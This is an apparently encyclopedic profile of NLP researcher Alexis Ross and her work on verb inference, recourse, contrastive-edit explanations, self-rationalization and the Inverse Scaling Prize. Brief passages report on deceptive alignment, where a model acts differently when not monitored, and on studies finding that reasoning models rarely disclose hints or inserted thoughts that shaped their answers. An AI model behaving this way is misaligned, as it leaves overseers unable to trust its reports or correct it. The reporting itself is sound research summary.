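# Alexis Ross: from explaining language models to modelling how students learn

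## Education, posts and collaborators

Alexis Ross is a researcher in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with programs for reading and writing human language. Most of her work is on language models, programs that learn to predict text and can use this ability to answer questions and carry out other tasks in words. She has studied how to explain these models' predictions and where they fail. At MIT she turned mostly to education, especially software that adapts to individual students. In January 2023 she was one of the winners of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones.

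According to her homepage, Ross graduated from Harvard in 2020 with a joint BA in computer science and philosophy, then joined the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, as a Predoctoral Young Investigator. A predoctoral post is a fixed-term, full-time research job for graduates considering a PhD, who write papers with the institute's staff and gain publications and references for their applications. Ross was on the AllenNLP team and worked on the robustness of NLP models, according to *Alexis Ross*, a speaker profile on the conference video site Underline. A later Underline profile gives the length of her stay at AI2 as two years. Her homepage also lists an undated internship at Microsoft Research.

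After AI2 she went to MIT for a PhD under Jacob Andreas, in the Language & Intelligence lab. She probably started in 2022, though her homepage doesn't list the year. She graduated in 2020, spent two years at AI2, and calls herself a third-year student on a page whose latest news item dates from September 2024. In April 2023 the US National Science Foundation selected her for its graduate research fellowship, which supports doctoral students for three years.

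### Verbs and function words

In the summer of 2018, two years before she graduated, Ross joined a team at the Frederick Jelinek Memorial Summer Workshop, a gathering on speech and language technology that Johns Hopkins University supports. This work led to two papers in 2019, her first published research.

She wrote one of them with Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University who studies how well language models capture meaning. It concerns whether a sentence implies that the clause inside it is true. Someone who hears "He does not know that the answer is 5" concludes that the answer is 5. With "think" in place of "know", the conclusion no longer follows. Linguists call a context veridical if it commits the speaker to the truth of what it contains, and they give each verb a signature with two marks, one for the plain sentence and one for its negation. "Know that" is +/+, because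 both sentences imply the clause after it. "Manage to" is +/−, since whoever did not manage to pass did not pass. "Refuse to" is −/◦, where the circle means no inference, and "hope to" is ◦/◦.

Ross and Pavlick (2019), in *How well do NLI models capture verb veridicality?*, tested whether a language model draws these inferences as people do. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Some researchers want a system to reproduce what follows from the words alone, while others want it to match what people conclude in context. Ross and Pavlick took the second view, so they needed human judgements. They collected sentences from MultiNLI, a large existing NLI dataset, and paired the clause after the verb with the original sentence and again with a negated copy. Three paid raters scored each pair from −2 (the clause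 is definitely false) to 2 (definitely true). The finished set covers 137 verbs in 1,498 sentences, which makes 2,996 pairs with the negated copies. The abstract's figure of 1,500 pairs evidently counts each sentence only once.

On average, people's inferences followed the signatures, but people also tended to draw conclusions from verbs that license none. When told that the GAO, a US government auditor, had indicated that it was unwilling to compromise, raters took it to be unwilling (1.7 on the scale). When told that it had not indicated this, they took it to be willing (−1.0), though it might have kept quiet. Inferences from the same verb could also differ between sentences, and the signature alone explained only about 11 per cent of the variation in scores. Ross and Pavlick concluded that building dictionaries of signatures into NLP systems would bring small gains at best. That seems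 right for signatures, but information about individual verbs would perhaps help more, because they also report that knowing which of the 137 verbs a sentence contained explained about 72 per cent of the variation.

The model was BERT, released by Google in 2018. BERT was originally trained to predict text, so it needs fine-tuning, or further training on examples of one task, to do NLI. Ross and Pavlick fine-tuned it on MultiNLI, leaving out the examples they had used to build their test. Its answers showed the same bias as the raters', but more strongly. People's scores spread over the whole scale, while BERT nearly always gave one label a probability above 99 per cent when the sentence had no negation. Its accuracy on those sentences was 34 per cent, about the same as random guessing among three labels. Its correlation with human scores was 0.63, though, well above chance. BERT ranked the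 sentences roughly as people did, and its errors came mostly from giving extreme probabilities where people gave intermediate scores.

Ross and Pavlick tested whether BERT's answers depended on the verb's role in the sentence or just on the presence of a word. They swapped verbs between sentences, turning "He attempted to overcome the sensation" into "He tried to overcome the sensation", and measured how much the answers changed. When "fail to" or "forget to" became the main verb, the answers changed a lot and came to resemble those for sentences that had originally contained it. When the verb was put in the subordinate clause instead, where it should make no difference, the answers barely changed for plain sentences but shifted somewhat for negated ones. The verb's position therefore mattered as well as the word itself, though the result was not entirely clean.

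Twelve people, including Ross and Pavlick, wrote the other paper, *Probing What Different NLP Tasks Teach Machines about Function Word Comprehension* (Kim, Patel and colleagues, 2019). They created nine tests of function words, such as prepositions, negations and articles, which carry little content but hold a sentence together. They trained copies of a sentence encoder (the part of a system that turns a sentence into numbers) on seven tasks, froze each copy, and trained a small classifier on its output to see what the encoder had learned. For example, an encoder trained on captioned photographs got 7 of 11 spatial uses of "below" right, as in boots that end below the knee, but none of the 6 abstract uses, as in a score below sixty.

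Which training task did best depends on the version of the paper. In the abstract of June 2019, Kim and colleagues rank CCG supertagging first, a task in which a program labels each word with its grammatical role. In the revised version they rank language modelling first and call CCG comparable. The reversal is small. In the revised version language modelling averages 62 per cent and CCG 60, and starting an untrained encoder from different random values shifted scores by about one point. CCG also reached its score with 38,000 training examples, against 30 million for language modelling. Human annotators averaged 83 per cent. Ross reports in *Publications* that the paper won the best paper award at that year's Joint Conference on Lexical and Computational Semantics.

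### Actionable recourse

Ross's next project, which did not involve language at first, concerned what people can do when a model turns them down, for example for a loan. Her co-authors were Himabindu Lakkaraju of Harvard, who works on explaining machine learning models, and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania, who works on making them trustworthy. The work began at Harvard, according to a footnote to Ross's name, and the paper gives both Harvard and AI2 as her affiliations. The preprint dates from November 2020, and Ross lists the paper under NeurIPS 2021.

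Recourse, in this literature, is a change that a rejected person could realistically make and that would reverse the decision, such as earning $1,000 more a year. Earlier methods searched for such a change after someone had built the model, and sometimes there was none to find. Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *Learning Models for Actionable Recourse*, moved the problem into the training itself, by choosing the model that minimises

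$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(g(x),y)+\lambda\cdot\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell(g(x+\delta),1)\right]$$

Here x is a person's data, y the correct label, g(x) the model's score and ℓ a penalty for error. The first term is ordinary training. In the second, Δ is the set of permissible changes (income may go up, age may not change), and the penalty is small if at least one of them would change the answer to yes. λ sets the weight of this second term. The formula adapts adversarial training, a technique for making models ignore small disturbances in their input. That technique guards against the worst disturbance, so it has a maximum where this formula has a minimum.

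A second step uses data held back from training to set the cut-off for a yes. This guarantees, with a chosen confidence such as 95 per cent, that at least 95 per cent of people either get a yes or have recourse. The guarantee holds only if future applicants resemble past ones. Ross and colleagues point out that approving everyone would also satisfy it, so the method should be judged by how much accuracy it keeps.

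They tried the method on census incomes, criminal defendants' risk scores, bail outcomes and German credit records. With the standard way of searching for a change, the share of rejected people who had recourse rose on all four datasets, including from 21 to 50 per cent on the census data and from 58 to 100 per cent on the defendants' scores. A faster search also found more recourse, but one that treats the model as locally linear found less than before. Accuracy fell on every dataset, by about one point on bail and by ten on the defendants' scores, although Ross and colleagues write that the method does not sacrifice performance.

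The 100 per cent rate on the defendants' data applies to only a small group. The published figures imply that the new model gave well over nine in ten defendants a favourable prediction outright, compared with about seven in ten for the ordinary model. The census result is better evidence, because both models approved about three people in ten and the new one still offered more than twice as large a share of the rest a way to reverse the decision.

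Recourse can also change a model's decision without helping anyone. For example, a borrower might raise their income, get the loan and then default. Ross and colleagues could not test this directly, since nobody knows what would have happened to the altered applicants. They did check that the altered records looked real, and classifiers did little better than chance at distinguishing them from real ones.

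### Collaborators at AI2

At AI2, Ross continued to work on changing an input until the prediction flips, but with sentences instead of loan applications. Her most frequent co-author there was Matthew Peters, who had led the work on ELMo, a language model released shortly before BERT. The ACL Anthology, the archive of NLP papers, lists four papers they wrote together. Ana Marasović, who researches how to explain what NLP models do, joined them on two: MiCE (2021), a method that explains a prediction by editing the text, and a 2022 study of models that write out reasons for their answers.

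Much of this work concerns spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the right answer in the training data without being a reason for it, so that a model relying on them goes wrong elsewhere. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), including Ross and Peters, use the word "amazing" as their example. It may go with praise in a collection of reviews, but a reviewer can also write "not amazing" or be sarcastic. They go further than most and hold that in complex language tasks every correlation between a single simple feature and the answer is spurious, because the context can always overturn it. On their analysis, realistic datasets get further from the ideal of having no such correlations as they grow, so collecting more data does not solve the problem.

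Ross was also first author of *Tailor* (2022), written with Peters, Matt Gardner and others. Gardner had led the paper on AllenNLP, the software library that shares its name with Ross's team. *Tailor* presents a system for altering sentences in controlled ways. Using it to alter about 2 per cent of a training set raised a model's score by 5.8 points on a test of whether it relies on shortcuts in sentence structure. Ross also worked with D'Arcy and others on *ARIES* (2024), which matched reviewers' comments on computer science papers with the edits made in response. Ten models struggled even to tell which edit answered which comment.

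### MIT and after

Jacob Andreas studies how machines learn language, and aims to build systems that people can instruct in words and that can report accurately on what they have learned. Zewe (2026), in *Learning the language of machine learning*, a profile for MIT News, describes him in November 2026 as newly tenured. His group's work, listed in MIT CSAIL's *Papers*, covers subjects as varied as sperm whale calls and the board game Diplomacy. Ross has worked with Andreas and others to test language models on familiar tasks with one rule changed, and her research on teaching is mostly joint work with him. Belinda Li led another project with both of them, *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* (2025). Its method, ERASE, rewrites or deletes outdated entries in a model's store of documents whenever a new document arrives. This raised accuracy by 6 to 13 points over the usual approach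 of only adding documents.

By September 2024 Ross was speaking about education at a Harvard panel on machine learning in science teaching and to the team behind LearnLM, Google DeepMind's models for learning. She also created cs-sop.org with Wu and Shen, a free collection of statements of purpose from past applicants to computer science PhD programmes. The site opened in October 2022, and Stanford's *general advice for cs phd applicants* links to it.

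Ross's position in late 2026 is unclear. The Anthology entry gives no affiliation for her, and none of her public profiles mentions a completed doctorate or a new post. The latest dated evidence of her working with Andreas is *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025), a preprint on modelling students' errors that they released that October. Her newest listed paper is *Scaling Collaborative Effort with Agents* (2026), written with first author Shannon Shen of cs-sop.org and twelve others. It proposes judging AI agents by how much more useful they become as a person puts in more work, instead of by whether they finish a task alone.

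## Explaining predictions by edits and written reasons

At AI2, Ross studied two ways of explaining what a language model does. One is to show how the input would have to change for the model to give a different answer. The other is to train the model to write a reason along with its answer.

### Why p and not q

Philosophers and cognitive scientists have long argued that human explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of an alternative they have in mind, and a good answer depends on that alternative. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) gives the example of looking in a drawer for a clean pillow case that is not in use. Someone would look there rather than on the bed because pillow cases on the bed are in use, and rather than in the laundry hamper because pillow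 cases in the hamper are dirty.

At the time, many popular methods explained a prediction by highlighting the words that contributed most to it. Highlighting both "clean" and "not in use" would give the same answer to both questions about the pillow case, without showing what would have to change for a model to choose the bed or the hamper. Highlighting also works only on words already in the text, but sometimes the important word is a missing one that would have changed the answer.

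Ross and her co-authors proposed explaining predictions by contrastive edits instead. Suppose a model f predicts y<sub>p</sub> for a text x, and someone asks why it did not predict y<sub>c</sub>. A contrastive edit is a change e to the text such that

$$f(e(x)) = y_c$$

The edit should be small, because people usually cite only a few causes, and it should read naturally, because a model may react unpredictably to garbled text. In one example, the model has to say how Ann and her children will get to Linda's home. Linda promises in her letter to meet them at the train station, and the model answers "by train". To explain why the model did not answer "on foot", the method, MiCE, changed "the train station" to "your home on foot". It also changed "our town is small" to "our house is small", which seems to have little to do with travel.

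### Finding the edit

MiCE uses two models. The predictor is the model being explained, and it stays fixed. The editor fills gaps in a text. Ross and colleagues built it on T5, whose original training included this task.

The first stage trains the editor. For each word in a training text, MiCE calculates the gradient of the predictor's score for a label, which measures how much the score would move if the word's numerical representation changed slightly. It masks the words with the largest gradients, between 20 and 55 per cent of the text, and puts the label at the front. The editor learns which words go with which label by learning to restore the missing words.

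In the second stage, MiCE searches for an edit that changes the prediction. It again masks the most influential words, but now puts the alternative label at the front, so that the editor fills the gaps with words that suit that label. MiCE looks for the smallest share of masked words that changes the prediction, using a four-step binary search between 0 and 55 per cent, and generates 15 versions for each share it tries. If no version succeeds, it keeps the three that most raised the probability of the alternative label (a "beam" of three) and edits them again, for at most three rounds.

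Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on film reviews (positive or negative), newsgroup posts (six topics) and multiple-choice questions about a passage. The predictors were versions of RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, and the alternative was always the answer the predictor ranked second. The results below come from editors trained on the predictor's own labels.

| Task | Predictor's accuracy | Predictions flipped | Text changed | Text changed with random masking |
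|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 95.9% | 100% | 17.3% | 25.7% |
| Newsgroup posts | 85.3% | 99.2% | 26.1% | 37.8% |
| Reading questions (RACE) | 84% | 91.5% | 33.1% | 44.0% |

The high flip rates are weak evidence for the design, because the search nearly guarantees them. An editor that had skipped the first stage still flipped the prediction for 99.5 per cent of the film reviews, but it changed 36 per cent of the text. Leaving the label out of either stage had a similar effect, roughly doubling the size of the edits to 33 or 36 per cent. The training therefore makes the edits smaller, although a reader may still find it hard to interpret an edit that changes a third of a passage.

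The MiCE paper measured fluency by how predictable a text was to a language model, and the edited texts were about as predictable as the originals. This is a loose measure. For example, to move a post about New York stadiums into the "alt" category, MiCE replaced the Giants and the Titans with the Atheists, presumably because the alt posts in this dataset come from a group about atheism.

Ross and colleagues also compared MiCE's edits with human edits to 76 reviews, made to reverse the opinion. The edits were similar in size (people changed 14.9 per cent of the text, MiCE 17.9), but MiCE changed only about 30 per cent of the words that people had changed. Some difference is to be expected, since the human edits were meant to change the correct answer, while MiCE's were meant to change the predictor's answer. But the low overlap also suggests that a prediction can have several contrastive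 explanations, of which MiCE returns one.

### Errors and shortcuts that the edits exposed

In one reading passage, George takes his friend Mark up in a small plane. Mark is terrified and thanks George for "those two trips", explaining that he means his first and his last. The predictor answered that Mark had gone up twice. The edit that produced the correct answer, "only once", changed the two trips to two tricks and rewrote the lines around the joke. This suggests that the predictor had taken the joke literally. A developer could follow up by testing other jokes and figures of speech.

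One film review praised the acting and the story and gave the film 7/10. MiCE changed the rating to 4/10 but left the praise, and the prediction became negative. To find out whether this was common, Ross and colleagues took the 902 edits that changed at most 5 per cent of a review and looked for words that MiCE removed or inserted unusually often. When MiCE was aiming for a negative prediction, the words it removed most disproportionately were 10/10, 8/10 and 7/10, and its insertions included "awful", "1" and "4". When it was aiming for a positive one, it removed 4/10 most disproportionately. A rating is good evidence of what a reviewer thought, so relying on ratings would do no harm on similar reviews, but anyone who took the predictor's 95.9 per cent accuracy as a sign that it understood the prose would be misled.

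They also planted a flaw to test whether MiCE's edits would reveal it. In a tenth of the training data for the reading task, they put "It is interesting to note that" before the sentence containing the right answer. The resulting predictor scored 84 per cent on the test, the same as one trained without the flaw, so accuracy did not reveal the problem. The phrase appeared in 17.2 per cent of MiCE's edits. At that rate, someone who read ten edits would have about an 85 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Highlighting could not have shown the phrase in passages that did not already contain it.

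These are demonstrations by the method's inventors, who did not test whether other developers find more errors with it. MiCE was also slow. An edit to a film review took about 15 seconds on average, and each round after the first required generating 180 texts and running the predictor 180 times. MiCE does not guarantee the smallest edit, because part of the edit might have been enough to change the prediction.

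### Related work on edited text

In *CREST*, Treviso, Ross and colleagues (2023) questioned whether very small edits are worth searching for, and instead trained a model to choose which words to replace. When CREST replaced half the words in film reviews, an outside classifier assigned the intended sentiment to 93 per cent of them, against 72 per cent for MiCE's much smaller edits. MiCE reached 83 per cent when it also replaced half the words, so about half the difference came from the size of the edits. This test suits edits meant as new training examples better than edits meant as explanations. For example, a glowing review with a rating of 4/10 is a poor example of a negative review, but it showed how the predictor worked.

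*Tailor* (Ross, Wu and colleagues, 2021) lets the user choose the change, for example replacing the place in a sentence with a time or making the verb passive. It was meant mainly for building tests and training data. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) shows when edited examples remove spurious correlations from a dataset. Under strong assumptions, the practical condition is that about half the edits change the correct label. A set of edited yes/no questions came close to this and lost most of its correlations, while a set of edited film reviews, in which every edit changed the label, kept them. The paper also introduces a statistical test that flags any word that occurs with one label more often than chance would explain. In SNLI, a large NLI dataset, the test flagged even "for" and "to". Ross used it in her next study, with Marasović and Peters.

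### Do written reasons make a model more reliable?

Self-rationalization means training a model to write a reason along with its answer. People write the reasons in the training data, so a model that learns to reproduce them might also learn to rely on what makes an answer right instead of on spurious correlations. Ross, Peters and Marasović tested this possibility in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022).

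They used two tasks for which such reasons existed: NLI, with up to 100,000 training examples, and commonsense questions, with up to 7,598. One commonsense question asked where to get a dog if you do not have one (a pet store, not the park or the neighbour's house). They fine-tuned a smaller and a larger version each of BART, T5 and GPT-2, with 140 to 774 million parameters. They trained each of these six models with and without reasons, on different amounts of data and from several random starting points, for a total of more than 700 trained models. The models wrote the answer before the reason, so writing the reason could not help them work out the answer, and any benefit had to come from training.

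Ross and colleagues tested NLI models for reliance on spurious correlations in several ways. They used two existing datasets. In HANS, sentence structure misleads models that rely on surface patterns, and in CAD, people had made small edits that changed the right answer. They also split the ordinary test data into easy and hard subsets, depending on whether a cue in the text points to the right answer. For example, "sleeping" usually goes with a contradiction in SNLI, so a pair containing "sleeping" is easy if the right answer is contradiction and hard otherwise. A model that relies less on such cues should do better on the hard subset and have a smaller gap between the two. For commonsense questions, they had only the subsets.

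With 1,000 NLI examples, training with reasons changed the scores of four of the models as follows, in percentage points (± one standard error):

| Model | CAD | Hard subset | Gap between easy and hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | +1.0 ± 0.6 | +1.4 ± 0.5 | −2.7 ± 1.7 |
| BART-large | +1.8 ± 0.3 | +2.0 ± 0.9 | −2.0 ± 1.9 |
| GPT2-medium | +0.8 ± 0.7 | +3.6 ± 2.2 | −3.9 ± 4.0 |
| T5-large | +0.6 ± 0.5 | −0.4 ± 1.1 | +2.1 ± 2.3 |

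The written reasons helped BART and probably GPT-2, but many of the gains are hardly larger than their error. T5-large showed no clear gain. Both T5 models did worse on HANS with reasons, at every amount of data. With 1,000 examples, T5-large lost 1.1 points there, but this means little because it scored about 52 per cent without reasons and guessing gives 50.

With more training data, the effect tended to reverse, and every model except BART-large did worse on at least some NLI tests when trained with reasons than without them. On commonsense questions, the gains on the hard subset were mostly no larger than their error, even with little data. With all 7,598 examples, training with reasons tended to hurt the performance of the smaller models and both versions of T5. Within each family, the larger model usually gained more or lost less.

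The content of the reasons mattered. When Ross and colleagues shuffled them so that each example had another example's reason, BART-large lost 2.5 points on the hard NLI subset instead of gaining 2, so the benefit did not come just from having more text to learn. On commonsense questions, BART-large's overall accuracy rose by 2.2 points with reasons why the right answer is right, but fell by 4.1 with reasons why the other options are wrong and by 2.3 with reasons that did both. This last kind is contrastive in the sense that motivated MiCE, so a form of explanation that suits people is not necessarily the best one to train on. GPT2-medium, however, gained from all three kinds, and slightly more from the contrastive reasons than from reasons for the right answer alone.

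A model trained to give reasons for its answers can depend more on cues like "sleeping" than one that gives none, and its reasons may not reveal this. People may well trust the model more anyway if its reasons seem sensible. Ross and colleagues concluded that self-rationalization can make a model less trustworthy, and that developers should not assume it makes a model more so. They did not measure whether the written reasons matched what had determined the answers, so the study is evidence about how well the models worked, and only indirect evidence about whether their explanations were true.

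### Explanations from newer models

These models are all outdated now. Current ones are far larger, can generate explanations on request, and often write out their reasoning before they answer. A user can ask one what would have changed its answer, without a separate editor or search. Researchers call the response a self-generated counterfactual explanation. It lacks the check in MiCE, which runs the predictor on every candidate edit to confirm that the edits it reports as successful change the prediction.

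In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked such explanations against the models' behaviour. They asked seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, to make simple decisions, such as whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, given its area and numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. Because they ran each model on every combination of values, they could calculate the smallest change that would flip its answer, which MiCE could not do for text.

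When Mayne and colleagues asked o3 for a change that would flip its answer, it always gave one that worked, but the change was usually much larger than necessary. To make a cheap house expensive, o3 proposed the largest house in the data, with four floors and 10,000 square feet, in 46 per cent of cases. When they asked for the smallest change, the models changed too little. On a similar task about incomes, the share of explanations that worked fell from 97 to 36 per cent on average. Across all tasks, the models found the smallest change about 15 per cent of the time. o3 compared distances perfectly in a separate test, so arithmetic was not the obstacle for it. Mayne and colleagues also read 30 samples of reasoning by a version of DeepSeek-R1, which never tried to predict its own answer and wrote as if some other model were making the decision.

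In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) report better results on tasks close to those of MiCE. They asked ten open models to edit film reviews and NLI examples to flip their own answers. The smallest Llama model succeeded on 4 per cent of the reviews and the largest on 89 per cent, averaged over three ways of asking. Only about half of the largest models' edits fell on words that people had marked as evidence for the answer. Asking a model to list the important words first usually brought its edits closer to people's choices, but did not consistently make the edits more likely to flip the answer.

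The two studies are compatible. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the text remained but did not test whether a smaller edit would have worked. It is probably also easier to reverse a review by swapping a few adjectives than to find the exact point where a model's answer about a house changes. Both studies tested models released in 2024 or 2025, so the best current models may do better.

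Studies of written reasoning have found similar gaps. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and others in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20 per cent of the time. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted thoughts into the models' reasoning, such as that they should avoid mentioning Lincoln. The answers mostly followed these thoughts, but DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the influence only 35 per cent of the time when the thought was plausible and 5 per cent when it was extreme. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models that reason before answering are generally more faithful than those that do not, but still not entirely faithful. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs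 it to get the answer right. In the 2022 study, the models gave their reasons after answering, so they did not need them to reach the answer.

There is also evidence in favour of explanations. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), one model predicted how another would answer a related question, and it did better after reading the other model's explanation. This held for every model tested. Explanations can thus be useful on average even if some leave out something that influenced a particular answer.

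Mayne and colleagues suggest that models explain themselves poorly because ordinary training doesn't reward them for predicting their own behaviour. In *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026), Jacob Andreas's group at MIT has since proposed adding such a reward by scoring a model's answers together instead of one at a time. For example, if a model's description of itself implies that it would refuse one request and accept another, training would reward it when its responses to the two requests match that description. The proposal, of which Ross is not an author, would address something the 2022 study left out, since self-rationalization trained models to reproduce people's reasons whether or not those were the models' own.

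## Testing where language models fail

Around the time she moved to MIT, Ross began writing tests that language models were likely to fail. She and Max Weiss of Harvard Medical School entered one in the Inverse Scaling Prize in 2022, and in 2023 she helped create eleven more with colleagues at MIT. Both projects concern models that seem to do an easier or more familiar task instead of the one they were given.

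### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Language models get steadily better at predicting text as developers train them with more parameters, text and computation, and they usually get better at other tasks too. There may be exceptions, because people's writing contains errors, prejudices and clichés, which a better predictor can reproduce more faithfully. When performance gets worse as models grow, researchers call it inverse scaling. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe the contest they ran to find examples.

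The organisers saw such examples as evidence about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. What people want from a model is hard to specify, so developers train it to predict text instead. A model can get better at predicting text while getting worse at what people want, and a task with inverse scaling is a measurable case of this. McKenzie and colleagues also mention deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to pursue the intended goal in training but pursues another one elsewhere. This might get worse with scale if larger models are better at noticing when someone is monitoring them, but nobody had observed it when they wrote.

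Each entry included at least 300 questions with answers, an argument for the task's importance, and results for GPT-3 models of several sizes. The organisers then ran the questions on unreleased models from Anthropic and DeepMind to rule out tasks that only exploited quirks of GPT-3. They offered up to ten third prizes of $5,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and a grand prize of $100,000. They counted 99 submissions over two rounds, including revisions of earlier entries. They awarded eleven third prizes, one more than planned, including one to Ross and Weiss in the second round.

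No entry won a higher prize. A grand prize required a steady decline on every model tested and a very convincing case that the failure mattered for safe use. McKenzie and colleagues thought many of the tasks suggested serious real-world failures but didn't demonstrate them strongly enough.

They sorted the winning tasks by probable cause. In four, the prompt conflicts with something the model learned from its training text. For example, when the prompt asked for a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy", larger models were more likely to prefer "fonder". One task involves a logical error that people often make and models may have learned from them. In two, the solved examples in the prompt are correct but misleading. In one of these, every sensible bet in the examples wins and every foolish one loses, and larger models learn to judge a bet by its result. The other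 four, including the one by Ross and Weiss, contain a distractor task, an easier task that a model can confuse with the intended one.

### Into the Unknown

Ross and Weiss called their task Into the Unknown. Each problem contains a description of a situation, a question that the description does not answer, and two further pieces of information. The model has to choose the piece that would help answer the question.

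In their example, Eric invites friends to dinner and plans to make fish tacos. He gets all the ingredients but makes grilled fish instead, and the question is why. Option A is that Eric was not missing any ingredients. Option B is that he learned one of his guests had a gluten allergy. Option A only repeats the description. Option B is correct because it adds information that suggests a reason, since tacos may contain gluten.

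The dataset has 1,824 questions of this kind. Paid annotators agreed with the intended answers on 98 per cent of a random sample, though the sample may have been as small as 50. The organisers checked every winning task this way, because a dataset with wrong answers marked as right would almost certainly show inverse scaling too.

The contest scored models on the probabilities they gave to the two options, not on anything they wrote. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.30 to A and 0.10 to B, and the rest to other continuations. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.75 and 0.25. The loss, or penalty, is the negative logarithm of the correct option's share:

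$$-\ln\frac{0.10}{0.30+0.10}=-\ln 0.25\approx 1.39$$

A model that splits the probability evenly between the two options has a loss of −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69, so this one does worse than guessing. Loss also rises with the probability given to the wrong option. If B's share of the probability fell to 0.05, the loss would rise to 3.00, even though the wrong option would be more probable in both cases. The published graphs for this task show accuracy, the fraction of questions on which the correct option got the higher probability.

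Ross and Weiss suspected that larger models would do worse because they are more sensitive to the words of the description, and so prefer the option that echoes it. They expected this only above a certain size, since a very small model is hardly sensitive to the description at all. The organisers explain distractor tasks in a similar way but predict a further change. A small model can do neither the distractor task nor the intended one, so it guesses and gets about half the questions right. A larger model can do the distractor task, so it gets most of them wrong. An even larger model may manage the intended task, and then accuracy rises again. Researchers call this fall and rise U-shaped scaling.

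In most model families, accuracy fell as the models got larger, and every family except GPT-4 ended up below 50 per cent. The fall was steepest for the largest versions of DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. McKenzie and colleagues also tested Anthropic's models at several points during training. As the models trained on more text, the smallest hardly changed, some mid-sized ones improved, and the largest got worse, which fits the threshold that Ross and Weiss expected.

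A model that did not understand the questions would get about half of them right, so these models, which scored below 50 per cent, must have preferred the redundant option. They may have preferred it because it repeated the description, but that option is also more likely to be true, so a model that chose the more plausible statement would make the same mistakes.

Two versions of GPT-4 did well. The organisers received these results privately and knew nothing more about the models, so they could not tell whether size or some difference in training was responsible.

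Ross and Weiss argued that the task matters for people who use a model to help them make decisions, such as someone trying to find the cause of their symptoms. The model may be most useful if it guides the person to hypotheses to look into instead of making a diagnosis, and for that it has to recognise what information is missing. A model that favours what the person has already reported could also reinforce a mistaken first impression. Choosing between two sentences is much simpler than such a conversation, so the test is only indirect evidence of how a model would handle one. Ross does not appear to have made any other public statement about AI safety. The prize paper has all the winners as co-authors, so its remarks on deceptive alignment are not evidence of her own view.

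### Do larger models recover?

One objection to the contest is that inverse scaling may be a passing phase. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, tested this with PaLM, a family of Google models. The largest PaLM took about five times as much computation to train as any model in the original contest. PaLM showed U-shaped scaling on six of the eleven tasks and steady improvement on one. Into the Unknown was among the four that still showed inverse scaling. This table gives PaLM's accuracy on it, in per cent, with different prompts:

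| Prompt | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 |
| With one solved example | 49.3 | 50.8 | 24.3 | 47.9 |
| With one solved example and its reasoning | 47.4 | 54.6 | 60.4 | 83.4 |
| With "Let's think step by step" | not tested | 45.0 | 38.4 | 39.0 |

The rise from 36.0 to 36.7 per cent is about 13 questions, too few to count as a recovery. McKenzie and colleagues, too, describe PaLM's results on this task as inverse scaling.

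The prompt made much more difference than model size. In the solved example with reasoning, Aaron cancels a trip to Paris. The reasoning includes the point that his taste for croissants is already known and so does not explain the cancellation, which effectively shows the model how to recognise the distractor. With that hint, the largest PaLM got 83.4 per cent right, while the smallest still did no better than guessing. The general instruction to think step by step hardly helped. Apparently, the largest model could do the task but did not work out from the question alone what the task was.

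In U-shaped scaling, accuracy sometimes recovers only partly. On the task with altered quotes, PaLM's accuracy fell from 54.6 to 31.0 per cent and then rose to 40.2. On the logic task, the right answer is always "yes", so the drop from 100 per cent for the smallest PaLM to 0 for the next may just reflect a change in which word the model tended to output. Performance can also rise with size and then fall, as it did on a task about ignoring instructions planted in a text. GPT-4's success supports the objection for Into the Unknown, but the results as a whole are a reason not to assume that a trend in smaller models, whether up or down, will continue in larger ones.

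Newer models can also use more computation on a question by reasoning longer before they answer. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, gave nine of the prize tasks to Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini with different amounts of reasoning. On Into the Unknown, accuracy stayed flat for all three models, and on the other tasks it mostly stayed flat or rose. The study compared longer and shorter reasoning by the same model, so its results do not settle whether larger models do better.

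Gema and colleagues did find new tasks on which longer reasoning hurt. In one, the model must count two items, such as an apple and an orange, in a prompt that also includes irrelevant statements about probabilities. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these questions right without extended reasoning, but only about 85 to 90 per cent with it. It sometimes reached the simple answer and then went back to the irrelevant numbers. Ross and Weiss described a similar failure, in which the model also gives too much weight to material in the prompt. But longer reasoning did not make Ross and Weiss's task harder, so the causes probably differ.

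### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

A model may do well on a task because it has learned a general method, or because it has often seen the usual version of the task. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tried to distinguish between these explanations by changing one of the task's usual assumptions. The nine authors included Ross, Andreas and Najoung Kim, who had helped run the Inverse Scaling Prize and test PaLM. These counterfactual tasks change the rule that determines the right answer, whereas MiCE edits a model's input until its answer changes.

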